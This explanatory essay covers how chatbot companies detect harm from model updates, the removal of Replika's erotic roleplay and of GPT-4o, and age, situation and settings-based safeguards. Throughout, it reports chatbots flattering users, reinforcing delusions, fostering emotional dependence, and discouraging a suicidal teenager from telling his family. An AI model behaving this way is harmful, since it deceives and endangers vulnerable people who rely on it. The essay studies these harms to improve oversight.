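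To detect rare harms, a company can deliberately choose difficult conversations, as Moore and colleagues did. If the old version handles 30% of them badly and the new one 40%, the formula above gives about 350 conversations for each version, far fewer than 314,000. The result would show that the update is worse for people in trouble, but not how many such people there are.

Researchers can also invent the conversations, which avoids using anyone's private messages. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios and ran each on four models. The simulated users followed a script, so the model's replies couldn't draw them in or calm them down. The conversations averaged about 18 exchanges, far shorter than the *DelusionEval* runs with 350 earlier messages added.

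OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already listed long conversations as one place where its safeguards fell short. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that, as a partial remedy, ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious danger. The notes and new training together improved safe responses by 39% in simulated suicide and self-harm cases that spread over several conversations. Users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes in everyday chats, so an A/B test of ratings would have given OpenAI no reason to add them.

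Some effects appear only after months of live use. The company could find them by keeping a random group on the old version after everyone else has moved. Because the group on the new version would be so large, holding back about 137,000 users would be enough to detect the invented rise. This would detect the harm only after most people had been exposed, but it could shorten the exposure from years to months. To detect it earlier, the company would have to limit the new version to a small group for months, which would delay its improvements for everyone else.

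The company could regularly survey both groups about their well-being, but many people would stop answering. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, but only 37.1% of the users completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, though no adjustment can fully recover what the missing people would have reported. They also did not assign anyone to use the app. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to either the companion app Replika or word games, but for only three weeks. A company with a held-out group could combine random assignment with a much longer follow-up.

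### When to roll back

A company can run distress classifiers throughout a rollout and agree in advance on a level at which it will restore the old version. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini after automated monitoring found more content flags, which shows that such a trigger can work within a week. When the flaw is entangled with behaviour users like, the trigger should count bad replies to people in distress as well as the number of people in distress. A sudden news event could raise that number without any change in the model, and a more inviting chatbot could raise it by getting people to reveal troubles they already had.

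Waiting for complaints is slower than detecting problems through a staged rollout. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse one and 15 days to fix another, partly because the early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. The third passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic reversed the change four days after release. It has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays at one stage for a while before moving to the next.

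Programmers dislike faults like these and report them, but people who enjoy a chatbot's agreement are much less likely to complain about it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using reasoning models to find failures nobody has defined, based on how users respond to them. That should help when a user objects or becomes confused, but it may miss cases like the baker's, because the baker would probably thank the chatbot.

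A company can write a rollout rule that doesn't depend on complaints. For example, it could keep an update at 1% of users for at least four weeks, and restore the old version if bad replies in flagged conversations rise by a quarter. A single severe case could pause the rollout until someone reads the conversation. The rule should also name a person outside the product team who decides whether to resume.

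### Testing on people who haven't agreed

If testers already suspect that an update encourages delusions, giving it to a random group of users tests that suspicion on them. In the invented example, about 63 of the 314,000 people with the new version would show signs of psychosis or mania because of the update. None of them would have agreed to the risk, and most would never learn they had been in a test. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues obtained ethical approval and informed consent for their trials and monitored participants throughout.

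The usual reply is that companies don't ask for consent before a full release either. A full release would expose everyone and lead to 160,000 extra cases a week, with no comparison group that could be used to detect them. This is a good argument for staging an update that the company would otherwise give to everyone at once. The argument is much weaker when the company has a specific reason for concern, because the company can also hold the update back, replay old conversations or retrain the model.

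The objection is also weaker when nobody knows which version is worse. The model people already use may be the more harmful one, as GPT-4o was when GPT-5 replaced it, and delaying the replacement then also harms people. A random comparison is fairly easy to defend under this uncertainty, provided the company has first run the tests that expose no users and will act on the comparison's result.

Asking permission would meet the objection more directly, but the group would then be made up of volunteers rather than a random sample of users. A company could instead ask all users in advance whether they accept trial versions, randomise among those who agree, and let them leave at any time. It could also keep people with recent signs of distress out of the early stages and use replayed conversations to estimate the effects on people like them. They would then first use the update at full release,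 so the company would need to monitor their conversations most closely at that point and be ready to roll back on less evidence.

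## What happens when a company takes away a behaviour users love?

When OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update within days, most people went back to a model they knew. Companies have also taken away behaviour that people had been used to for months or years. This happened with the companion app Replika in February 2023, and twice with OpenAI's GPT-4o, in August 2025 and February 2026.

In each case, some users described the change as the loss of a friend or partner. Their grief is a harm caused by the removal. It also shows how much they had come to depend on the chatbot, and that dependence is one reason a company might want to change it.

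### Replika in February 2023

Replika lets people create a character to talk to as a friend, partner or mentor. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with their character. Basic conversation was free, and subscribers paid $19.99 a month for extras that included erotic roleplay (sexual conversation with the character).

On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Without warning users, Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay everywhere, including for adult subscribers outside Italy. Characters that used to join in now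 said "let's change the subject", and users didn't know why or how long the change would last. Some users of the free version, which had never included erotic roleplay, also seem to have found that their characters' personalities had changed.

Replika's parent company, Luka, removed erotic roleplay for adults in response to a concern about children. *AI Gossip* (2025) reports that users felt betrayed by their Replika as well as by the company, and quotes one who wrote, "It's hurting like hell." Moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let everyone who had signed up before 1 February return to the original version of their character, with erotic roleplay restored. Newer users did not get this choice.

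De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts with mental health terms, such as "I feel alone" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Posts did not turn negative in the same way in early 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the season and a general dislike of updates are poor explanations. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad. In 60, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described losing it altogether.

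The figures can't show how many users suffered. Replika had about 2.5 million active users, but only 3,784 people wrote the posts. The number of posts per day quadrupled after the removal, and many of the extra posts may have come from people who rarely wrote anything until they had a complaint. The number of posts with mental health terms rose steeply but remained small.

Two surveys in the same paper help explain why users reacted so strongly. In one, 101 Replika users rated themselves as closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In the other, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing different things on a 100-point scale. They gave Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. The researchers recruited these people through Replika communities, where the most devoted users gather, so the average user is probably less attached.

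### GPT-4o's two removals

Replika sells relationships, whereas OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant. OpenAI presented the replacement of GPT-4o as an upgrade. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users began protesting within hours of the change. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites a student who told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

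| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users |
| Within days | Gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers as an optional older model |
| Late September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user had chosen |
| Late October 2025 | Promised, through Altman, to keep GPT-4o for paying adults for the time being |
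| 29 January 2026 | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it, with a temporary exception for business and education customers |
| 3 April 2026 | Ended the exception |

Between August and February, users who wanted GPT-4o had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a sub-menu for each new chat. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. During those months, OpenAI also made its newer models warmer. It said these subscribers' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a friendly style or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

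At a live question-and-answer session with Altman in late October, questions about GPT-4o far outnumbered all others. Altman called it "a model that some users really love" and said it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek outlet To Vima. OpenAI hoped eventually to build models that people would like more.

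### OpenAI's reasons for the retirement

OpenAI said in its notice that it was retiring GPT-4o mainly because the improvements to its replacements were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. The notice did not mention harm. According to the report in To Vima, people briefed on the decision gave the *Journal* another reason. They said officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes was hard to contain, and that the company preferred to move users to safer models.

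These reasons are compatible, and the sources described the difficulty of containing harm as only part of the decision. But the 0.1% figure is weak evidence that few people would miss the model. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, so they couldn't have chosen GPT-4o, and paying users had to look for it every time. Also, 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people, and the *Journal* said the number could be in the hundreds of thousands.

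If harm was an important reason, OpenAI left users without information they needed to judge the decision. People who hear that a model is unpopular can reasonably ask the company to keep it for the few who want it. If they hear that the company couldn't make it safe, they can dispute the evidence or reconsider their own use. OpenAI may have said little out of kindness, since staff had worked on announcing the retirement in a way that respected users. It was also facing lawsuits over the model, which gave it a reason to be cautious about discussing harm.

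### Who kept access to GPT-4o

Individual users lost access to GPT-4o but kept their old conversations. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, these now continue by default with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o for another seven weeks, until 3 April, but only in Custom GPTs, chatbots that customers set up with their own instructions.

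OpenAI also said that GPT-4o would remain available to developers through the API, but this was true only of older versions. On 17 February, OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API model it had introduced to match the version in ChatGPT. According to Wu, the newest dated version still available to developers was from November 2024. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) gives February 2026 as the end of API access to GPT-4o, which seems to be right only for the version that ChatGPT users knew. Someone who learned to use the API to keep a companion would therefore have found a model with none of GPT-4o's 2025 updates.

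Organisations that might lose an application thus had longer to adjust than people who might have relied on the model as a confidant. This makes some sense if OpenAI was mainly worried about emotional reliance, because a company's document assistant is unlikely to encourage a delusion. The short life of one of the replacements is harder to defend. OpenAI had said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o shaped GPT-5.1, but it retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had settled on it had to adjust again.

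### What users said they had lost

Lai collected 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first week of protest over GPT-4o. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One creative professional called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Another user, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

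Lai found signs that people were angry about how OpenAI had removed the model as well as about losing it. Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about lost choice. But only 31 posts used such strong language, and people who write that a company forced something on them are already close to making a claim about rights. The posts in the study came from 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have shaped the results.

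Wu followed the campaign for longer, gathering 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to sort them by content. About 23,000 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
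| Its conversational style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

In 46% of the posts containing a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42%, they asked it to restore or maintain access, and in 1%, they asked for compensation or another specific remedy. These percentages are approximate because Wu had completed only a preliminary check of how the posts were sorted. One person had recoded 200 posts for the reasons given, but nobody had yet done the same for the demands.

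People who post under #keep4o have already taken a side, so neither study can show how ChatGPT users in general felt. De Freitas and colleagues avoided this problem in a later study by using general forums about Replika and ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article from Harvard University's news service, describes the study. The researchers compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's February 2023 update and ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

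The ChatGPT result is more informative because the earlier study had already covered the Replika update. It shows that people can react to changes in a general assistant much as they do with a companion app, though less strongly. The difference in strength might have been smaller if OpenAI had taken as long as Luka did to restore the old version. De Freitas cautioned that the study measured language, not clinical illness, and that people who post on these forums probably react more strongly than the average user.

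### Did OpenAI act too soon or too late?

Some users believe GPT-4o saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt. According to To Vima, he also credits it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents, and calls its removal "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in Cambridge, England, who has an AI persona named Jayce, fears that the distress of losing GPT-4o could lead some users to suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions related to the model's retirement.

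For well over a year, OpenAI offered people a confidant in GPT-4o, and some built part of their lives around it. The company then withdrew the model, partly because of the harm it had done to others. Those users' case for keeping it doesn't depend on GPT-4o having feelings or always having given good advice. A safer model may also give less protection to a person at risk of suicide if they don't want to talk to it.

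Research on similar events gives this fear some support. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew an AI companion, and analyses 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. The researchers compared the 90 days before each event with the two weeks after it, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. In a typical event, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, and the odds that it expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterwards.

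The increase in suicidal expression is uncertain, because the range of plausible values includes no change. The estimated increase was larger when a company removed something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself, than when it made the service less convenient. The researchers counted posts, not suicide attempts, and used software to classify them. Some of the increase may have come from a change in who was posting.

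Some people think OpenAI should have retired GPT-4o sooner because of the people it harmed. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, called the retirement overdue and said many people were "still in their delusion". Jay Edelson, a lawyer in some of the lawsuits over GPT-4o, said OpenAI should have acted faster and accused it of having known that its chatbot was killing people.

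On this view, OpenAI's mistake was bringing GPT-4o back. It had a safer model in August 2025, as later tests by Kirgis and colleagues confirmed, but after customers protested, it made the more dangerous one available for another six months. The protest was also poor evidence that GPT-4o was good for the protesters. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. People may be especially unwilling to give up a chatbot that confirms their delusions.

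Neither side's cases show how often GPT-4o helped or harmed people. It was the default for so long that it would probably dominate a list of chatbot-related delusions even if it were no worse than other models. Estrella can't know whether a different model would have helped as much that night. Both sets of cases also leave people out, since petitions can't include users who died and people who feel that a chatbot saved them have no reason to contact a victims' group. OpenAI could have found out more after August 2025, when some subscribers went back to GPT-4o while others stayed with GPT-5, by comparing signs of distress in the two groups over the following months and adjusting for how attached people had been beforehand.

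Both complaints can be justified. The longer GPT-4o remained available, the longer it could harm some users and the more time others had to come to depend on it, which made its eventual removal more painful. Both problems would have been smaller if OpenAI had caught the flaw before GPT-4o had spent a year as the default.

### Does warning people help?

Companies have removed companions with different amounts of notice and left users with different things.

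| Removal | Notice | What users could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic roleplay, February 2023 | None | The app and their character. Earlier users could return to the original version after seven weeks. |
| Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023 | About a week | Nothing from the company to ease the change |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance, but users complained that it gave no notice of GPT-4o's removal | Their conversations. Subscribers got the model back within days. |
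| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About two weeks | Their conversations, with newer models that had adjustable warmth |

The best evidence for giving users notice is an experiment by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), *No Time to Say Goodbye*. People felt less loss at the end of an immersive AI interaction if they had received a warning. The warning reduced the feeling by about 1.55 standard deviations among people who had formed a strong bond and 0.81 among the rest, both large effects. It had no apparent commercial drawback in the short term. But the end of an interaction in an experiment is very different from losing a companion someone has confided in for a year.

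Evidence from real removals gives weaker support for advance notice. Do and colleagues found no clear difference in immediate distress between events with and without adequate notice. The odds of depressive language then rose about 1.4% a day faster when notice was inadequate, which would add up to roughly 21% over two weeks. However, this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also used a single date for each event, so they couldn't separate distress at the announcement from distress at the removal.

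In Wu's data, the number of #keep4o posts climbed quickly after the January announcement of GPT-4o's retirement and peaked around the retirement itself, at a higher level than in August 2025. Two weeks' notice didn't prevent an outcry, and may have enlarged it by giving campaigners time to organise. The number of posts is weak evidence of how much any one person suffered. Soulmate's users also had a warning, but in a study of 58 of them by Jaime Banks, cited by Do and colleagues, people often described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another service.

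The evidence for practical help is stronger than the evidence for notice alone. Do and colleagues counted a company as offering help if it provided at least one concrete measure, such as an export of conversations, continued access to the old model, a refund, a farewell or mental health resources. Only 8 of the 30 events included such help. When companies offered none, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 49% more at the time of the change than when they offered some. The difference then shrank by nearly 4% a day, so on these estimates it would have disappeared after about ten days. Because the analysis covered only 19 events and grouped many kinds of help together, it can't show which measure works.

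In particular, it can't show that exporting conversations reduces distress. Many users clearly want to keep something, and *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes the elaborate routines that members of one Reddit community use to preserve a companion through an update. But a transcript doesn't contain the model that wrote it. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites research in which people who had moved their companions to other platforms doubted that the companions were still the same. The user who said Rui could not exist without GPT-4o would have had the same doubt about ChatGPT, which kept the old conversations but used a different model to answer.

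### The option to go back

De Freitas and colleagues tested Luka's eventual remedy, a return to the old version, in an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. Participants imagined an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Half were told they could return to the original. Participants then rated how much they would mourn, out of 100.

| Imagined update | No option to return | Option to return |
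|---|---|---|
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

The option to go back reduced mourning after a bad change, but mourning stayed well above its level when nothing had changed. When nothing had changed, the option increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. A company that offers a way back after every minor update could therefore cause needless worry. However, people were reacting to an imagined event, and they can misjudge how they would feel.

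Users may also find a loss harder to accept if they think it can be reversed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) analysed about 800 Reddit posts about the end of relationships with AI companions. People who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the relationship, by reloading old conversations or looking for ways around new restrictions. One wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." People who had chosen to end the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure.

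This interpretation is based on posts and doesn't measure recovery. The evidence is also not entirely consistent, because the paper's summary table lists the same cycle of attempted repairs for endings that users chose. People who leave by choice are also probably readier to leave. Still, the pattern fits what happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's reversal in August showed users that protest could bring the model back, and Altman's promise in October had no end date. Users spent the autumn demanding assurances that the model would stay, but they still lost it. If OpenAI had brought it back for a fixed period announced at the outset, people might have had time to adjust without being encouraged to hope for more, but none of these studies tested that.

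A replacement similar to the old model could in principle spare people the loss altogether. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 302 companion users imagined that their chatbot had become more capable. Mourning was 14 out of 100 when nothing changed, 21 when the companion only understood language better, and 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with hundreds of other users. People can thus accept a better model fairly easily if the relationship stays the same, but technical improvement does not make up for a change in the relationship.

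OpenAI tried to provide such a replacement by making GPT-5's successors warmer. Most use did move to them, although ChatGPT's default settings would have moved most people anyway. A warmer model can comfort people who miss GPT-4o's friendly tone, but it probably won't comfort someone like the baker if he misses hearing that his plans are good.

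## Can a company keep the behaviour and limit who is exposed to it?

A company can keep a popular behaviour for some users and withhold it from others. Nobody can tell in advance which users the behaviour is likely to harm, so the company has to decide who gets it based on things it can observe, such as a user's age, what they have just typed, which settings they chose or whether they pay.

### By age

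OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, the account's age, the times of day they are active and their usage patterns. If the user is probably under 18, ChatGPT adds protections automatically. An adult misclassified as under 18 can remove them by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as calling this a privacy compromise for adults but "a worthy tradeoff".

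OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

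The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives an error rate of about 10% for the system that estimates users' ages, but doesn't separate minors taken for adults from adults taken for minors. The breakdown matters because a company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the system wrongly restricted 10% of roughly 700 million adults, about 70 million people would have to prove their age or use the chatbot with a teenager's restrictions.

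These errors helped stop OpenAI's planned version for adults. In October 2025 Altman announced that adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from December. OpenAI postponed the feature twice, then shelved it in March 2026 without setting a new date. All eight of the company's advisers on well-being had warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way in. The Next Web also reports that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and that some investors saw "relatively small upside". In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have released it by early December.

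OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and promised, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), that the chatbot would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, had already begun testing how ChatGPT treated teenagers, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in all. The Youth AI Safety Institute's report on the results, *ChatGPT for Teens*, rates the product an "unacceptable risk".

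Testers registered several ChatGPT accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and the test can't give an error rate for real teenagers. But OpenAI says it chooses the safer version when its information is incomplete, and it had very little about these new accounts.

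The accounts that did get the teenage version were not much better protected from attachment. The testers sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most replies were functionally the same as before the launch. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, as it had before the launch, but when asked "Are you cheating on me?" it answered as a partner would.

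OpenAI disputes the assessment and says the testing didn't reflect how its teenage safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). The underlying model may also have changed between July and September, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new settings. The replies that stayed the same break OpenAI's stated rules whether or not the model changed. The results suggest that an age limit works best on content a company can define and refuse. An inviting manner is present in every reply, so removing it, even for one age group, requires retraining the model or changing its instructions.

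Two companies decided to stop minors from chatting freely with AI characters. Character.AI ended open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s in November 2025, but still let them use other features, such as making stories. Meta said in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version. Teenagers could still use its general assistant, Meta AI, which Common Sense Media has found to miss clear signs of self-harm in teenagers' conversations.

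A rule like Character.AI's is easy to test, because a teenager's account either opens the chat or doesn't. But the company still has to identify the teenagers, and those already attached to a character lose it, which causes the kind of distress adults showed when Replika changed. Whether the rule left teenagers better off depends partly on where they went instead. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported the company's bankruptcy in October, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because the company was also facing claims that its products had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

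In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. This objection is strong for a general assistant that helps with homework, but weaker for a character whose main purpose is companionship. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. However, the Youth AI Safety Institute says parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

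Even perfect age prediction would leave most of the problem unsolved. The recruiter who believed he had broken the internet was an adult, and so is the baker. OpenAI explains that extra safety settings become optional when a ChatGPT user turns 18, but turning 18 doesn't make anyone less prone to delusion or loneliness.

### By situation

A company can instead respond to what is happening in the conversation. OpenAI did this in 2025 by letting ChatGPT move sensitive conversations to another model. In outline, when a classifier detects signs of distress, a more careful model writes the reply. Other users keep the behaviour they like, and the company doesn't need to know anyone's age or medical history.

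False alarms also matter less here than when a company is trying to count cases, since each one only gives a healthy user one cautious reply. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and the company makes its classifier so sensitive that it wrongly flags ten messages for each real one. That would still affect only one ordinary message in a thousand. The benefit depends on how much better the second model is. If the two models differ as much as the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, switching could prevent many bad replies.

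Screening misses people who don't sound distressed. Someone becoming manic may write about a brilliant discovery, and the baker writes about the first thing he has felt hopeful about in months. An agreeable chatbot's encouragement is most harmful in reply to messages like these. Common Sense Media (2025) found a similar gap in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, which had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

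The simplest response to a person in distress is to refer them to someone who can help. For the test of ChatGPT for Teens, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a referral. Testers sent these prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
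| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger, and most of it came from prompts about depression, other mood problems, mania and psychosis. For depression, the share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell only from 88% to 77%.

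A model can give out fewer hotline numbers and still help people just as well. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped to test GPT-5 in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that its advice for specific conditions was better than a generic suggestion to call a hotline. Clinicians who reviewed the version for teenagers also judged much of its advice sound. When referrals are constant, people can stop reading them. ChatGPT offered a resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted one. The drop in urgent language is harder to excuse, since a teenager who has taken something dangerous needs to know to get help immediately.

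Restricting a behaviour to protect users can also remove the parts of it that keep them safe. Nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to these 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards. Chatbots often use follow-up questions to keep people talking, so removing them might protect against overuse. But many of the lost questions were safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint or had chest pain. ChatGPT also still invited users to continue in other ways. It told a tester describing symptoms of psychosis, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing."

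Safeguards of this kind also weaken as conversations get longer. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. A check that counted only hotline referrals would have recorded some successes. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. Vasan's team found that GPT-5 handled single disclosures well but couldn't detect harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations, and the temporary safety notes it introduced in May 2026 address the same weakness.

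Stored information about a user no longer helps once it is deleted. A tester posing as a 13-year-old told ChatGPT about voices, secret messages and three days without sleep, then asked it to forget this, saying it was a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it still recommended speaking to an adult.

Alerts to parents, by contrast, failed at the beginning. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. Weeks of testing on older accounts produced four alerts. OpenAI said accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts could work. That could explain some of the missing alerts, but some of the accounts had been linked for longer.

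Break reminders are meant to interrupt long use, whatever the subject. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat rather than the total time a person spends, so someone who opens a new chat for each subject could continue all evening without seeing one. The test did not measure whether people stop when they see a reminder.

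During an escalating conversation about psychosis, ChatGPT showed a tester two replies and asked which they preferred. OpenAI has used such comparisons to train its models. A company that detects distress well enough to change the reply could also stop asking for ratings then, which would keep the preferences of people in crisis out of its reward signal.

### By the user's own choice

Users can adjust ChatGPT's style, warmth and enthusiasm in its settings, which OpenAI describes as giving people more control over how ChatGPT "feels to use". If these settings change only tone, they are a good answer to part of the dilemma, because people who want a friendly chatbot can have one without imposing it on others.

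Warmth settings may change more than a chatbot's tone. Ibrahim and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to be warm can make it less accurate, though Shi and colleagues avoided most of that loss in one model by limiting the warmth to emotional content. The effect of a warmth setting therefore probably depends on the model and the instructions behind the setting. A company can test this by asking the chatbot the same questions at every setting, including questions from users who are sad, mistaken or insistent. It should approve the warmest setting separately, since a good average across all settings could hide a bad result there.

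A control that left agreement untouched could still increase attachment, as relationship-seeking did in the trials by Kirk and colleagues.

Who chooses which setting is less clear. People who already feel close to a chatbot have the most reason to make it warmer, and some of those who went back to GPT-4o said they preferred its warmth. As an invented example, suppose 10% of all users choose the warmest setting, but 40% of those with heightened attachment do. If 0.15% of all users show such attachment, 0.6% of those on the warmest setting would, which is four times the overall rate. The company could truthfully say that 90% of users had avoided the setting, even though 40% of the people it was most worried about had chosen it.

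Someone who knows they are easily flattered could instead choose "candid", and the baker might do so if a friend warned him. But users often mistake a model's agreement for objectivity, and people who don't notice the flattery have no reason to switch it off. OpenAI could learn more by randomly assigning new users a default setting and comparing signs of distress and attachment after several months. Comparing people who chose their own settings wouldn't separate the effect of the setting from differences between the people who chose it.

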